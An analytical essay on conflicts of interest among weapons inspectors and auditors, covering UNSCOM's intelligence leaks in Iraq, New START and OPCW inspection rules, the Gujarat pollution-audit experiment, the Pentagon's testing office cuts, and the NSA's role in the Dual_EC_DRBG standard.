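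The complaint about the Board is stronger. *Iran Slams IAEA Board's Flawed Resolutions*, from the Hezbollah-aligned outlet Al-Ahed News, reports the Iranian mission's argument that the Board cannot deal with the cause of the dispute while it "embraces the aggressor as a member." The United States does vote on Iran's compliance after bombing its plants, and no rule requires it to abstain.

One way to test for partiality is to compare the Board's treatment of Iran with its treatment of South Korea, an American ally. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not formally find non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council. South Korea's experiments involved tiny amounts, and it reported them itself, whereas Iran had hidden a much larger program for nearly two decades. Those differences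 could justify more lenient treatment, but they do not rule out favoritism toward an ally.

Iran also says that the agency passed confidential information to Israel, including the names of scientists who were later assassinated. Iran has not published convincing proof. But a government planning an attack could learn something useful from inspections without a leak, because the agency's reports describe sites and quantities of material and go to the Board, where the United States has a seat. Even if every inspector obeys the Statute, Iran has reason to fear that a report locating its remaining uranium would help someone bomb it.

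Grossi has a personal conflict of interest by the OECD's definition, because he has sought to become secretary-general of the United Nations, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a candidate. This conflict would not clearly bias him against Iran, however, since Russia and China also have vetoes and voted against the September resolution.

Iran's mission says Grossi has acknowledged that the attacks disrupted inspections and that Iran's security concerns deserve consideration. At the November meeting, Iran's ambassador said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, Press TV reported. He has a point about how the disruption began, but if an attack entitles a country to keep inspectors out indefinitely, the agency loses track of the material just when that country has the strongest motive to build a bomb. The agency cannot force its way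 in, and the Board has sent the case to the Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China can each veto any action.

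## Arms inspectors with national loyalties

Iran's fear that inspection could help someone bomb it has a precedent in Iraq. From 1991 to 1998 the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons, using experts lent by governments. Some of those governments, above all the United States, thought they might have to fight Iraq again. An inspector who looks for missiles at a military base also sees how many guards it has and how its officers communicate. That knowledge is useful to the inspector's own government, which could not have sent anyone onto the base without the disarmament agreement.

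Such a government has reason to want more visits, while one that hopes to sell goods to the inspected country has reason to want fewer. Even if the inspectors are completely honest, their governments still choose which experts to lend and which tips to pass on.

### Why UNSCOM relied on governments

The Security Council created UNSCOM after the Gulf War to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. UNSCOM had no intelligence service and relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments, as the United Nations (2000) acknowledged in its plan for a successor. Few people outside weapons programs can recognize a nerve gas plant, and borrowed experts cost the United Nations very little.

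UNSCOM also needed to know where to look. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) reported that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as defectors' tips or satellite photos, and that they were running out of leads. The arrangement did produce results. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions, and in 1995 Iraq finally admitted that it had made biological weapons.

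Divided loyalties caused trouble almost immediately. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, recalled that American team leaders had reported their findings directly to Washington during a 1991 inspection. He said he objected strongly and stopped it.

Iraq often moved documents and equipment before inspectors arrived, so UNSCOM's leaders approved an operation, code-named Shake the Tree, to listen to the radios of the units that moved them. But some of the people who hid the weapons also belonged to Saddam Hussein's inner circle, so intercepts about concealment could reveal a lot about that circle and give the United States military information. A US official described the intelligence unrelated to disarmament as "a kind of windfall."

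### What reporters found in 1999

The press disclosed the radio operation in January 1999. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported that American agents working under UN cover had eavesdropped on the units that protected Saddam. US officials then acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a byproduct of the search for weapons (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

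Two months later Gellman (1999) reported a more serious allegation in the Washington Post. UNSCOM had installed cameras at Iraqi factories and research sites, and inspectors had been collecting the tapes in person. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. American technicians built and maintained the system. According to Gellman's sources, these technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the relays to pick up the Iraqi army's microwave communications. Microwave signals are difficult to intercept from aircraft and satellites because they travel in a narrow beam between towers.

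The intercepted messages were mostly ordinary military traffic, with little bearing on banned weapons. Gellman reported that the United States told neither Ekéus nor his successor, Richard Butler, about the antennas, though the CIA did tell their American deputy.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lent and paid most of UNSCOM's staff | The United Nations plan of April 2000 | Undisputed |
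| The United States received intelligence from UNSCOM's work | US officials confirmed it in January 1999 | They said the purpose was to find weapons |
| US technicians hid antennas in the camera relays without UNSCOM's permission | Unnamed officials and classified documents that Gellman cited | Ekéus doubted it, and the State Department would neither confirm nor deny it |
| The United States used UNSCOM to try to overthrow Saddam | Lynch reported that the purpose was unclear | US officials denied it |

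The hidden antennas probably existed, but the public evidence does not prove it. Gellman had several sources and gave dates and technical details. Spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat the government's earlier denials. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds that a White House spokesman would not discuss whether information had been withheld from UNSCOM. But Ekéus pointed out that the relays stood outdoors under Iraqi control, and that Iraqi agents regularly took them apart and should have noticed anything odd.

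If Gellman's account is right, the conflict of interest affected a deliberate decision. US officials told him they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control but went ahead because they thought the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery was unlikely. The United States put the inspections at risk for information about troop movements, even though it wanted Iraq disarmed more than almost any other country did.

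### The loss of access

Iraq had complained for years that UNSCOM was a cover for espionage. In late 1997 Iraq expelled the American inspectors, and in 1998 it stopped cooperating altogether. UNSCOM withdrew its staff that December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq did not let inspectors return.

The press reports appeared after the breakdown, so they cannot have caused it. Iraq had obstructed inspectors from the beginning, when it certainly had weapons to hide, and would probably have resisted a neutral body too. But the reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. Arms Control Today said they might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Governments that wanted to end the pressure on Iraq could now cite American officials' admissions.

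During nearly four years without UN arms inspections, Western intelligence agencies had to estimate Iraq's arsenal from old records, defectors and satellite pictures. They wrongly concluded that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. Continued inspections would have let the agencies check their estimates against inspectors' findings, but might not have prevented the mistake.

### One-way intelligence

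In 1999 a UN panel advised that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. That December the Security Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its head was Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer who had run the IAEA.

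Blix's plan put most of the staff on UN contracts and barred them from taking instructions from governments, as the IAEA's Statute does for IAEA staff. UNMOVIC could use government-paid experts only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. Iraq's oil exports funded the inspections, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*, so the inspectors did not depend on donations from interested governments.

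Under the plan, governments could give intelligence to UNMOVIC but not receive it. They had to deliver it to Blix or to one office, whose head judged its usefulness and shared sensitive material only with people Blix had named. UNMOVIC could still tell governments what it wanted to know. This was hard to avoid, but a government asked about a particular factory learns what inspectors suspect and what they have not been able to find out.

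The new rules had other limits. A confidentiality rule is difficult to enforce once an inspector has gone home, and a US official had said in January 1999 that Americans on UNSCOM's teams were debriefed after they finished. Governments can also spy on the inspectors. Blix later said he suspected the United States had bugged his office and home, though he had no proof.

UNMOVIC lost some expertise by replacing the staff. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professionals had left, and those who remained had to compete for the new jobs. According to de Messieres, some Security Council members wanted to keep experienced arms control specialists out to placate Iraq, and Blix was resisting them. UN contracts reduced the influence of governments that lent staff, but Council members could still press Blix about whom he hired.

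Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until late 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. The inspectors then made more than 700 visits in less than four months. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, though they could not account for everything Iraq had once made. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and their own search afterwards found no stockpiles either. Blix said that the tips governments had given him seldom led to anything.

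UNMOVIC did not confirm the claims of the UN's most powerful member state, which is fairly good evidence that it resisted bias. The evidence that it prevented leaks is weaker, because it worked in Iraq for only a few months and successful spying might never have been discovered. Even as an independent body, it could not make governments wait for its conclusions.

### Inspectors who openly represent one side

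The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each country sent its own officials to inspect the other. The American teams worked for an agency inside the Defense Department, and both governments assumed that inspectors would report everything they saw.

Reciprocal inspection gives each government a reason to limit its demands. American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect almost any site at short notice. When the Soviet Union seemed ready to agree in 1987, the United States backed away because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American weapons plants and intelligence facilities. The final treaty allowed inspections only at sites the two countries had listed. This protected secrets on both sides, but inspectors could not search for missiles hidden elsewhere.

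The rules for each visit were detailed. The host country received the inspectors' names in advance and could object to any inspector. Its escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout, and inspectors could use only equipment that both countries had agreed on. If inspectors wanted a photograph, an escort took it and each side kept a copy.

Each country could make 185 short-notice visits over 13 years, starting at 20 a year, then 15, and finally 10. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and the inspections ended in 2001 as planned.

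Similar rules applied to long-range weapons under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), in force from 1994 to 2009. American inspectors made more than 600 visits under the treaty, and Russian inspectors made more than 400. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

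A New START inspection of a missile base shows how the host could answer an important question without revealing much else.

1. The host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried.
2. The inspectors chose one missile.
3. The host opened its nose, with covers over the warheads to hide their design.
4. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the number with what the host had told them.

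If inspectors saw something that the host said was not a nuclear weapon, they could check it with a radiation detector.

Even a small number of these checks could discourage large violations. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles, and inspectors checked ten missiles a year at random. They would have about a 65 percent chance of finding a violation in the first year, and 88 percent within two years. If the country cheated on only 2 percent of its missiles, the chance in the first year would be about 18 percent. These figures assume that the host could not remove the extra warheads after learning which base the inspectors would visit. To prevent this, the treaty restricted movements at a base before an inspection.

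Both countries used nearly all the inspections they were allowed. They had completed 328 by March 2020, and the quota for the first nine years totaled 324.

### After New START

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia closed its sites to American inspectors. It complained that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, a claim the United States denied. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding data and canceling Russian inspectors' visas.

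New START's expiry on February 5, 2026 legally ended the yearly inspections and twice-yearly data exchanges described in SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*, but no inspector had visited a base for almost six years. Satellite images can be used to count silos, but they don't show how many warheads are inside a missile. The effect of the missing inspections was already visible in an American assessment, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

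In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump called the offer a good idea but the United States never formally replied. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did, but neither government can now send inspectors to check.

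The Trump administration wants a new arms control agreement that includes China. When Trump met the Chinese and Russian leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, they announced plans for talks on reducing nuclear risks but no arms control agreement, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

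That imbalance would make reciprocal inspection harder to negotiate. With eighteen visits a year in each country, outsiders would see a much larger share of China's forces than of America's. A country with a small arsenal may also depend more on keeping its missiles' locations secret, since an enemy would have fewer to destroy.

### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses international staff and includes many of the protections that rival governments use against each other's inspectors. It took effect in 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW staff routinely visit declared sites. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on the suspected member's territory.

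A government can reject any proposed inspector within 30 days of acknowledging the OPCW's list, and does not have to give a reason. It can also object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* forbid a government to remove anyone from an inspection team once it has received notice of the inspection. A government can therefore exclude someone it believes to be a spy, but cannot delay a visit by objecting to the team at the last minute. If rejections leave the OPCW short of inspectors, its director-general can take the problem to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states.

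A challenge inspection team cannot include nationals of the accusing or the accused country. The accusing country may send an observer. The accused country can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deliberately makes it difficult to block a challenge inspection. Under its article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Council has 12 hours to stop one, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, must vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. An accused government therefore needs far more supporters on the Council than it would if the Council had to approve each inspection by majority vote.

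The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* require that the inspected state get at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The two sides may then argue over the boundary of the site, but the state must provide some access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. Vehicles leaving the site during the wait must be recorded, and inspectors can examine many of them, but they cannot search people or private passenger cars. Four and a half days is too short to dismantle most factories without leaving traces, but long enough to remove a notebook or a small sample.

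Under managed access, the inspected state can hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by removing papers, covering equipment or logging off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking for particular banned or controlled substances, so that a sample does not reveal an unrelated industrial process. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

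In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is innocent. If it won't let inspectors walk around a room, for instance, it might let them look in from the doorway. Inspectors must not collect information that is clearly unrelated to the accusation or keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

Managed access works best when a narrow test can answer the inspectors' question. A detector can test for nerve agent without recording how an aircraft factory makes its paint. Managed access works less well when the evidence consists of plans or research notes, because an inspector has to read a document to know whether it is relevant.

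The challenge inspection system is hard to judge because no government is known to have requested an inspection in the first 25 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) shows that the organization was still preparing to conduct one after 28 years. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack at Douma.

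Governments have reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. The request must include the relevant information behind the suspicion, which could expose a spy or show how well a satellite works. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. The United States has also weakened the system with a 1998 law that allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The convention lets a state limit what inspectors see on those grounds, but not refuse them entry.

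### Bias, leaks and refusal

Reciprocal inspection leaves each side's bias in place. Each team reports to a government that may want to believe the worst of the other, and disputes go to a joint commission in which neither side can outvote the other. This works tolerably well if the two governments only need to satisfy themselves. It is much less useful for persuading other countries, which have no reason to trust either team. More governments might accept a finding from UNMOVIC or the OPCW, provided the inspectors are independent.

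Covering sensitive items and restricting inspectors to listed equipment prevents leaks more reliably than promises of loyalty. UNSCOM had the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and its staff could take what they learned back to their governments. UNMOVIC kept the wide access but employed its inspectors through the UN instead of their governments. New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention let the host hide unrelated secrets before inspectors enter, which protects those secrets even from a dishonest inspector. But the host could also hide a violation this way, and Iraq's behavior in the 1990s explains why the Security Council did not offer it the same protection.

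When a country stops cooperating with reciprocal inspection, the other side can retaliate at once by closing its own sites. That threat helped keep American and Soviet inspectors at work through some very tense years, but it failed after Russia invaded Ukraine, when both governments were willing to give up inspecting each other's weapons. Iraq had no right to inspect American bases, so it could only shut inspectors out, and the Security Council then had to choose between sanctions, force and doing nothing. If an OPCW team is obstructed, it must describe the obstruction in a report to every member state, including those with no stake in the dispute. The report cannot force access, but it makes a refusal harder to pass off as a disagreement with one hostile government.

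## Who selects, pays and rechecks the inspector

The Security Council changed who employed its inspectors in Iraq, but it did this only once and changed much else at the same time, so nobody can measure how much the new contracts helped. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide better evidence, because researchers there randomly chose which plants could keep hiring their own auditors and which had to accept an auditor someone else picked.

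### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, sampled the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

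*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The 240 control plants continued to choose and pay their auditors, while the other 233 had new rules.

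1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

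The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete for business with the firms they checked. Late in the second year, they also rechecked some control plants, whose auditors did not know that rechecks were possible.

| Result late in the second year | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
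| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. At control plants, 59 percent of the rechecks showed airborne particles above the limit, compared with 7 percent of the auditors' reports. Honest audits could also produce many readings just under the limit if plants adjusted their equipment to meet it as cheaply as possible, but then the rechecks would have found many such readings too.

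The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 firms worked for both groups, and they reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned than at the others, so the rules did not simply attract more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. Plants with assigned auditors polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its responses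 were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. For violations of less than 1.5 times the limit, under 10 percent were.

The evidence is weaker for pollution than for reporting. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were real because the same plants had long records of violations. They also estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, but they call these figures far from definitive.

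The regulator was persuaded enough to require random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Four changes at once

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Some parts might also not work alone. Without rechecks, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business.

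Some clues point to the separate effects. At plants with assigned auditors, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when pay began to depend on accuracy. That suggests the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors at control plants also became more accurate after a recheck, which Duflo and colleagues treat as tentative evidence that rechecking works on its own. Extra income alone probably doesn't explain the results, because audit firms working in both groups had the same money whichever plant they were visiting.

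The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they checked. About 30 percent of plants in each group also submitted no audit in a given year, a problem that better auditors cannot fix.

### When the audited party is a government

Until 2011, Italian mayors chose the auditors who examined their towns' budgets. A national reform then introduced a random draw, which each town adopted when its current auditor's term expired, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. Because towns switched at different times, researchers could compare those that had switched with those that had not.

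Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns with randomly assigned auditors had better budget balances and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. The improvement was largest where mayors had previously been most likely to influence their auditors. This is good evidence that the remedy can work on governments, but it is less direct than the Gujarat evidence because Vannutelli measured the towns' finances and not the accuracy of the audits.

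In both cases a higher authority imposed the auditors. No higher authority can do this to a national government unless the government has signed a treaty or its own legislature insists on auditors. Even the foreign experts who review nuclear regulators come only by invitation. A central fund also provides less independence if the government that wants the technology decides how much money the fund gets.

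Random assignment requires many auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year. For a secret weapons program, only a handful of outside experts may have the right knowledge and security clearance, and many of them will have worked for the program or its contractors.

Punishment may be the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. The plants that cut their pollution there faced a real risk of losing their electricity, but Konisky and Teodoro found that American regulators were less likely to fine public facilities than private ones. An honest audit of a government program may therefore change little unless a legislature or a court acts on it.

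### The Pentagon's independent tester

The US Department of Defense has an internal inspector for the weapons it orders, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. Congress did so after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and a House colleague (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

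The military services run the tests, in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. The office approves the test plans for major programs and writes its own assessment of the results. The department cannot put a major weapon into full production until the office has reported on it.

The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The director advises the defense secretary but also reports to Congress every year. If the report is classified or otherwise restricted, the director must by law give Congress an unrestricted version at the same time. The office can delay full production by withholding its approval of a test plan, but it cannot stop a weapon on the basis of bad test results.

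The F-35 fighter shows the limits of this arrangement. In early 2024 the office found serious shortcomings in the aircraft while the program's managers were seeking approval for full production. The department approved it a month later, Defense Daily reported, and the public saw the findings only after a watchdog group obtained a redacted copy. The approval may still have been right, since a flawed aircraft can be worth buying. The manufacturer had already delivered nearly 1,000 of the jets by then, so a refusal would have come very late.

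### The staff cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 15 military personnel and 30 civilians, at most one of them a senior executive. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

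GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined what happened next. Its breakdown of authorized civilian positions shows that some areas recovered much better than others.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
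| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Before the order, the office had 126 authorized civilian positions, according to a GAO figure quoted in Warren's letter, and 82 civilians at work, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order cut the civilian staff by 76 percent measured against the first figure, or 63 percent against the second.

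The number of weapons programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. But the staff who remained after the cuts told GAO they had to cover more programs, some in subjects they did not know well. They also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months.

The office's staff were particularly worried that the military services would avoid tests by using a fast-track route for buying weapons. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route.

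Much of this evidence comes from employees with an obvious interest in a larger office. Military Times also points out that GAO identified a risk, not a faulty weapon that had reached troops. The lack of a known fault is only mildly reassuring, because the office's tests are one of the main ways to find one. In the reactor example, a regulator that skipped the test also had no bad results on file.

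The reason for the cuts is disputed. Bertrand (2025), in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, reported that the office had put Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system, on its oversight list in late April. Days later, the administration's cost-cutting team asked to meet with the office. An unnamed defense official believed that the administration feared what independent tests of Golden Dome might reveal. The Pentagon said the cuts were unrelated to the project.

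The timing is suspicious, but the office might have lost people anyway, because the administration was cutting staff across the government that spring. A stronger reason for doubt is that a year later, according to GAO, the department had still produced no analysis to justify the reorganization.

Congress tried to protect the office in the fiscal 2026 defense act, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out his or her legal duties. But the law lets the secretary, whose weapons the office tests, make the first judgment about how much is enough. The administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft.

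### Unclassified reports behind a login

On July 30, 2026, the office's new director, Amy Henninger, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. Readers now need a military access card to see them. According to the Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the department said foreign adversaries could use artificial intelligence to combine harmless details into a picture of American weaknesses. At Henninger's nomination hearing in 2025, Warren asked her to promise that the reports would inform the public as much as possible, and she replied, "Yes, Senator. To the maximum extent possible."

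The concern about combining details is reasonable and might justify leaving some of them out of future reports, but it is a poor reason to withdraw old reports, which any foreign government could have copied years ago. POGO, the group that had obtained the F-35 findings, discovered that the files were still available on the same website on August 17 to anyone with the direct links, and posted its own copies.

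Members of Congress can still get the director's reports, but voters, journalists and outside engineers are now less likely to notice a problem that Congress would prefer to ignore.

### Six choices in designing an audit

A promise of outside auditors, such as the one in the September 2026 White House accord on artificial intelligence, means little until someone settles the details. There is good evidence on some of these details and almost none on others.

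The Italian reform provides the clearest evidence on whether it matters who chooses the auditor, because the new appointment system took effect separately from the rest of the 2011 budget package. But the reform took the choice away from mayors and introduced a random draw at the same time, so it cannot show whether having a ministry pick auditors by hand would have worked as well.

Random assignment may sacrifice some expertise to reduce bias, which matters because Vannutelli found larger benefits where the auditors had more expertise. For complicated work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year so that they have time to learn. The Pentagon's test office had four civilian positions for all of air warfare in June 2025, so it had very few people to assign at random.

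There is some evidence about the effect of payment from credit ratings as well as from Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the idea that payment causes bias, although the agencies may have differed in other ways.

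Rechecking can be a serious threat even when it is infrequent. If each visit has an independent 20 percent chance of a recheck, an auditor who invents readings on five visits has about a 67 percent chance of facing at least one, rising to 89 percent after ten visits. But the rechecker must be able to repeat the measurement. GAO can examine how the Pentagon's test office is staffed and managed, but it does not repeat the F-35 test flights to check the office's findings.

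Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on an inspector's right to publish. The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator, not the public, and plants still reduced their pollution, so publication is not always necessary. Publication probably matters more for the Pentagon's tester, who has no power to punish anyone and has to persuade people who do.

There is also no good measurement of what protecting dissenting staff achieves. In Gujarat, plants could not dismiss an assigned auditor, but that rule was introduced along with other changes, so its separate effect is unknown. At the Pentagon, the only evidence is GAO's finding, quoted by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, that senior deputies had kept the testing office running smoothly between administrations and given it more equal standing with military leaders. Hegseth's reorganization eliminated those deputies' positions. The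 president has to give Congress reasons for dismissing the director, but that rule does not cover the people who do most of the testing work. A secretary who disliked their findings could abolish their jobs and call it a reorganization, and outsiders would find it hard to prove the real motive.

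## Agencies that both protect and exploit computer systems

The US National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, secures the systems that carry American military and intelligence secrets. It also gathers foreign intelligence by intercepting communications and breaking into computers, so a fault in a computer system can be valuable to it. By contrast, the military gains nothing by leaving in place a fault that the Pentagon's testers find in a fighter jet.

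For most of the agency's history, these missions seldom conflicted. Greer (2010), an NSA lawyer, described them as two separate arenas, one mostly foreign and the other mostly domestic. Soviet forces used Soviet equipment, so an American codebreaker could exploit a weakness in it without endangering anyone at home. Today governments, companies and criminals around the world run much of the same software. If the NSA finds a flaw in Windows, it can use the flaw to read a foreign ministry's files or tell Microsoft, which will then fix it on the ministry's computers along with everyone else's.

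Secrecy used to help agencies both protect computer systems and exploit them. The President's Review Group, a five-member panel that President Barack Obama appointed in 2013 after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, pointed out that the military could once order its own units to quietly fix a weakness in their systems. Nobody can secretly tell millions of civilians to install a patch, so protecting them also warns the NSA's targets.

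### The random-number standard

An agency with this conflict can also affect the work of one without it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes encryption standards for civilian federal agencies, and companies around the world adopt them. NIST does not gather intelligence, but the law required it to consult the NSA.

The NSA's advice has sometimes made standards stronger. In the 1970s it changed part of the Data Encryption Standard without explanation, and outsiders suspected sabotage. Years later they realized that the change protected against a kind of attack they hadn't known about at the time. But the NSA also argued for a shorter key, 56 bits instead of 64, which made it 256 times easier to break the encryption by trying every key.

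A later dispute concerned Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random-looking numbers that computers turn into secret keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. The NSA contributed the method to an industry standards group, and in 2006 NIST included it in its own standard as one of four options. The fullest public account of the dispute is the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), which includes assessments by outside experts.

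The method uses two published points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. In each round, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number s and outputs most of the result. It also multiplies P by s to get the secret number for the next round.

Someone who chose the points so that P = d × Q, and kept d, could multiply the output, s × Q, by d to get s × P, which reveals the next secret number and all later output. In a common version, the generator leaves out 16 bits of each result, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities. Cryptographers call a hidden weakness like this a trapdoor.

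NIST had several warnings. Researchers noticed the possible trapdoor in 2005, before NIST published its standard. In 2006 other researchers showed that the output was not random enough, a flaw that alone should have disqualified the method. After the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about the trapdoor in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the method.

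NIST staff later told the reviewers that they had asked whether there was a trapdoor when they should have asked whether there could be one. At the time, NIST had no expert on this kind of mathematics, and the Defense Department was already using the method. NIST did add instructions for generating other points, but it still recommended the NSA's points, and products had to include them to pass its testing program. NIST could easily have removed all doubt by choosing new points at random in public.

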